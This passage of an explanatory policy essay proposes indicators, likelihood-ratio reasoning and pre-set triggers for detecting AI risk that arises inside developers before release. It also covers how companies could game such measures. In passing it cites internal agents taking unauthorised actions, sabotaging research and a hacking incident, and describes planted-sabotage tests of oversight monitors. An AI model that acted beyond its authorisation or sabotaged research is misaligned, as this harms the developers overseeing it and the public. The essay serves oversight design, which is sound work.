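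|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents by stage | Larger share inside developers | Larger share among customers | More at every stage, similar shares |
| Internal-public gap | Wider* | Narrower | Wider* |
| Release delay | Longer* | Shorter* | Longer or shorter* |
| Internal share of computing power | Higher | Lower | Similar, while both amounts grow |
| Updates to public models | No more frequent | More frequent* | More frequent* |
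| New internal checkpoints | More frequent* | No more frequent | More frequent* |
| Gains found after release | Larger* | Larger* | Larger* |

A wider gap also fits the third hypothesis, since faster progress alone can widen it. If risk is growing both before and after release, the release delay could lengthen or shorten, because more dangerous models need more testing but stronger competition pushes developers to release sooner. Larger gains after release fit all three hypotheses, because tests before internal use can also miss the abilities that appear after release.

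Only incidents and the computing share have a different reading in every column, because both compare the two sides directly. But outsiders get little reliable data on either indicator.

Some of the other indicators are more useful in pairs. If internal checkpoints become twice as frequent while the frequency of public updates stays the same, that favours the first hypothesis, whereas an increase in both favours the third. Chan and colleagues recommend combining their metrics of AI research for similar reasons. In their example, a company uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while the AI's work contains more defects, which is more worrying than either change alone.

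The table leaves out the possibility that total risk stayed the same or fell. A company's gap could widen in a year when better internal controls more than offset the added risk, so a change in an indicator does not prove any of the three hypotheses.

### Likelihood ratios

A reading with an asterisk can still be informative if it fits one hypothesis better than another. The likelihood ratio expresses how much better:

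**likelihood ratio = chance of the reading if hypothesis A is true ÷ chance of the reading if hypothesis B is true**

Suppose an observer thinks the gap would widen in 60% of years in which risk moves to before release, but in only 20% of years in which risk grows both before and after release. A wider gap then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the hypothesis that risk is moving. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reading doesn't help to choose between the two hypotheses.

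To combine several readings, the observer starts with the odds that seemed right beforehand and multiplies by each ratio:

**new odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio**

In an invented example, the odds start at 1 to 1 that risk is shifting to before release rather than growing both before and after it. The gap then widens (a likelihood ratio of 3), the internal share of computing rises (2), and the release delay lengthens (2). The new odds are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

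This is probably too confident. A longer delay widens the gap by itself, so two of the three readings may reflect a single fact. Without the delay's ratio of 2, the odds are 6 to 1, or 86%. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) likewise tell planners of flood defences that several signposts together make a stronger signal than one, but that planners must correct for correlation between them to avoid overconfidence.

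Dropping the delay completely is right if the observer estimated the gap from it. If an evaluator measured the gap by testing both models, the delay may still add evidence. The observer should then compare how likely a longer delay is under each hypothesis, given that the gap has widened. If it is 52% likely under the first and 40% under the second, the ratio is 1.3 and the odds are 7.8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

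These odds also leave out the possibility that risk is moving after release. To include it, the observer can give all three hypotheses the same starting chance and multiply the chances of the two remaining readings under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a wider gap | Chance of a higher internal share | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving before release | 60% | 50% | 30% | 81% |
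| Moving after release | 10% | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Growing on both sides | 20% | 25% | 5% | 14% |

The first hypothesis is still six times as likely as the third, but it falls from 86% to 81% because the second now has a small share of the total probability.

All these inputs are guesses. There is no record of past years in which we know whether risk arose before or after release, so nobody can check how often the gap widened in each kind of year. If the gap's ratio were 1.5 instead of 3, the odds of 6 to 1 would fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The calculation is more useful for catching double counting and finding which judgement two people disagree about than for its final percentage.

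Published figures need one more adjustment because companies choose what to publish. Suppose a company announces that an unreleased model has solved a famous problem. If the company would have had such a result to announce under any of the hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however impressive the result is.

### From a signal to a trigger

A company or regulator that has estimated a probability of 81% still has to decide what to do. Planners facing slow and uncertain changes, such as sea-level rise, often make this decision in advance. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) defines a trigger as a critical value of a signpost beyond which planners should carry out an action they have already specified. A signal comes before the trigger. In Deep South Challenge's New Zealand guide, *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing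 climate* (2021), planners review whether they are meeting their objectives at the signal and start the next action only at the trigger.

The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from flooding, responded to early signals that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed. It studied the consequences but has not yet changed what it builds. In June 2026, OpenAI had a signal but apparently no trigger, and its staff let a hacking test continue despite the alert about its software store.

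A trigger has to come early enough for the action to take effect. Haasnoot and colleagues' method works backwards from the point at which the present plan stops being adequate, allowing for the lead time, which is the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the next action. If the indicator changes at a steady rate, this gives:

**trigger level = unacceptable level − rate of change × (lead time + reporting delay)**

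Suppose a regulator decides that a gap of eight months is unacceptable unless outsiders test models before staff use them. The gap is growing by half a month every month, and the tests take four months to organise. The trigger for organising them should therefore be a gap of 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6 months. If the figures also reach the regulator three months late, the trigger should be a reported gap of 8 − 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 months.

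The table gives a possible signal and trigger for each indicator. The thresholds are made up for illustration, and setting real ones would require data that companies haven't published.

| Indicator | Signal | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents by stage | An internal agent takes an unauthorised action outside the company | A second serious case begins within 120 days | Cut internal agents off from the internet until outsiders have tested their isolation |
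| Internal-public gap | 3 months | 4.5 months | Have outsiders test each stronger model before internal use |
| Release delay | Staff have used an unreleased model for 45 days | Staff have used it for 90 days | Send the regulator a safety case for further internal use |
| Internal share of computing power | Staff use of unreleased models takes twice as much computing as a quarter earlier | It passes 2% of all computing | Cap it until monitoring covers every agent |
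| Updates to public models | Repeated queries detect an unannounced change | A short safety test differs from the last fully evaluated version by more than normal variation | Repeat the full evaluation |
| New internal checkpoints | Staff start using a checkpoint before its evaluation is finished | It scores 10 points higher on a hacking test than the last evaluated checkpoint | Return staff to the evaluated checkpoint until the tests are finished |
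| Gains found after release | A later test uses up half the safety margin | A later test uses up the whole margin | Tighten safeguards for customers and staff, then retest |

For the four indicators of internal use and for new checkpoints, a false alarm mostly wastes research time. Agents sit idle, staff work with a weaker model, or a safety team spends weeks on an unnecessary report. A missed alarm could lead to another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, or to months of undetected sabotage in the company's research. After release, a false alarm wastes an evaluator's time or makes the model refuse legitimate requests. A missed alarm at that stage gives every customer access to a model with a capability or weakness that its safeguards weren't built for.

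These costs determine how sure anyone needs to be before acting. If the action would prevent the harm, it is worth taking when:

**probability of harm > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)**

Here the cost of a missed alarm is the harm minus what the action would have cost. If a false alarm costs $20 million and a missed one costs $180 million, acting makes sense whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. But most of the harm may fall on outsiders. If the company would bear only $20 million of the $180 million, it would save money by waiting until the probability passed 50%. This is a good reason not to let companies set their own triggers alone.

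Stronger evidence may also be needed for some actions than for others. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading a trend by its p-value, the chance of seeing a trend at least that strong if nothing had changed. For example, a signal might count as strong below 5%, moderate from 5% to 15%, and weak from 15% to 25%. A weak signal can justify preparation or research, while an expensive and lasting commitment normally needs a strong one. They make an exception for defences that take 20 to 30 years to build, because waiting for certainty may be too risky. Most of the actions in the table are easy to reverse, so moderate evidence would probably be enough.

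They also distinguish between signposts that track causes, such as sea level, and those that track results, such as flood damage. Causes usually give earlier and clearer signals, but results are more convincing to the people who have to act. The computing share and the gap are closer to causes, and incidents are results, so it makes sense to start preparing on the basis of the first two, even if only an incident would persuade a company to stop work.

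Some existing rules resemble triggers. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats evaluations as integral to a model's whole lifecycle, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the code's lighter evaluations at "trigger points" before a model reaches the market. Anthropic's safety policy also ties a prepared action to a condition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent third party reviews a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The weakness is that Anthropic judges its own redactions.

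### When a measure has consequences

A company has more reason to distort a figure that can delay a product or stop research than one that nobody acts on. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people treat it as a target.

Vague definitions make distortion easier. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer, and said the substance had not changed significantly. In the version Chan and colleagues quote, the threshold was compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but it used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, so the finding doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A trigger should fix its baseline in advance so that a company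 can't later choose one that gives the result it wants.

**Renaming versions.** If every new model needs a full evaluation, a company can avoid this by releasing a substantially changed model under the old name. If a rule limits how long a model may stay in internal use, the company can restart the time limit by giving a barely changed model a new name. An auditor can check names against digital fingerprints of the weights, which change whenever the weights do. Fingerprints don't show how much a model has changed, so the auditor also needs to run the same short test on both versions. Outsiders can look for unannounced changes in public models by querying them repeatedly.

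**Redefining the end of training.** Suppose a rule requires 60 days of testing between the end of training and release. A company could declare training finished on 1 June, keep training the model until 10 July but call it "calibration", and release it on 31 July. It would report 60 days, but testers would have had the final version for only 21. The declared date can be checked against the computing log, which records the last job that changed the weights. Staff access logs can similarly confirm the date of first internal use.

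**Moving use between accounting categories.** If staff use of unreleased models takes 3% of all computing and the trigger is 2%, a company can relabel half of that use as experiments and report 1.5%. An auditor who sees every category would see computing for experiments rise by the same amount in the same month. The auditor could also compare reported use with researchers' hours. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how long researchers spend directing AI tools and reviewing their output. If those hours keep rising while reported use halves, the company should have to explain why. More efficient models would be an innocent explanation, which the auditor could help test by counting the tokens the agents produced.

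A company can reduce its recorded incident count by monitoring its agents less. Planting incidents helps detect this. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which testers instruct a model to sabotage research and measure how often the company's oversight systems catch it. Suppose a company records eight real incidents in a year when its monitors catch 40% of planted ones, and six the next year, when they catch 20%. The recorded count fell, but the estimated true number rose from 20 to 30. This estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may be wrong because a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

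**Releasing early to shrink the gap.** A company three weeks from finishing its safeguards could release its best model now and bring the gap to zero. This would avoid the trigger for stricter internal tests but expose customers to a model with unfinished safeguards. Unlike in the other cases, the reported gap would be true, so an audit of it would find nothing wrong. An observer would have to compare the gap with the results of safeguard tests at launch and with incidents among customers over the following months. The release gate should therefore keep its own minimum tests, whatever the gap. A company might also open the model to everyone in name but set a price or usage limit that keeps nearly all customers on the old one, so the observer should check how much of customers' use has moved to the new model.

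Outsiders will need companies' cooperation for most of these checks. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate company figures, as some already do for benchmarks, or that companies hire them to collect the data under a standard protocol. The second arrangement would give companies fewer chances to adjust the results, since they wouldn't label their own computing or survey their own staff. It would work best if the evaluator sampled the original logs and the company learned only afterwards which weeks had been chosen.
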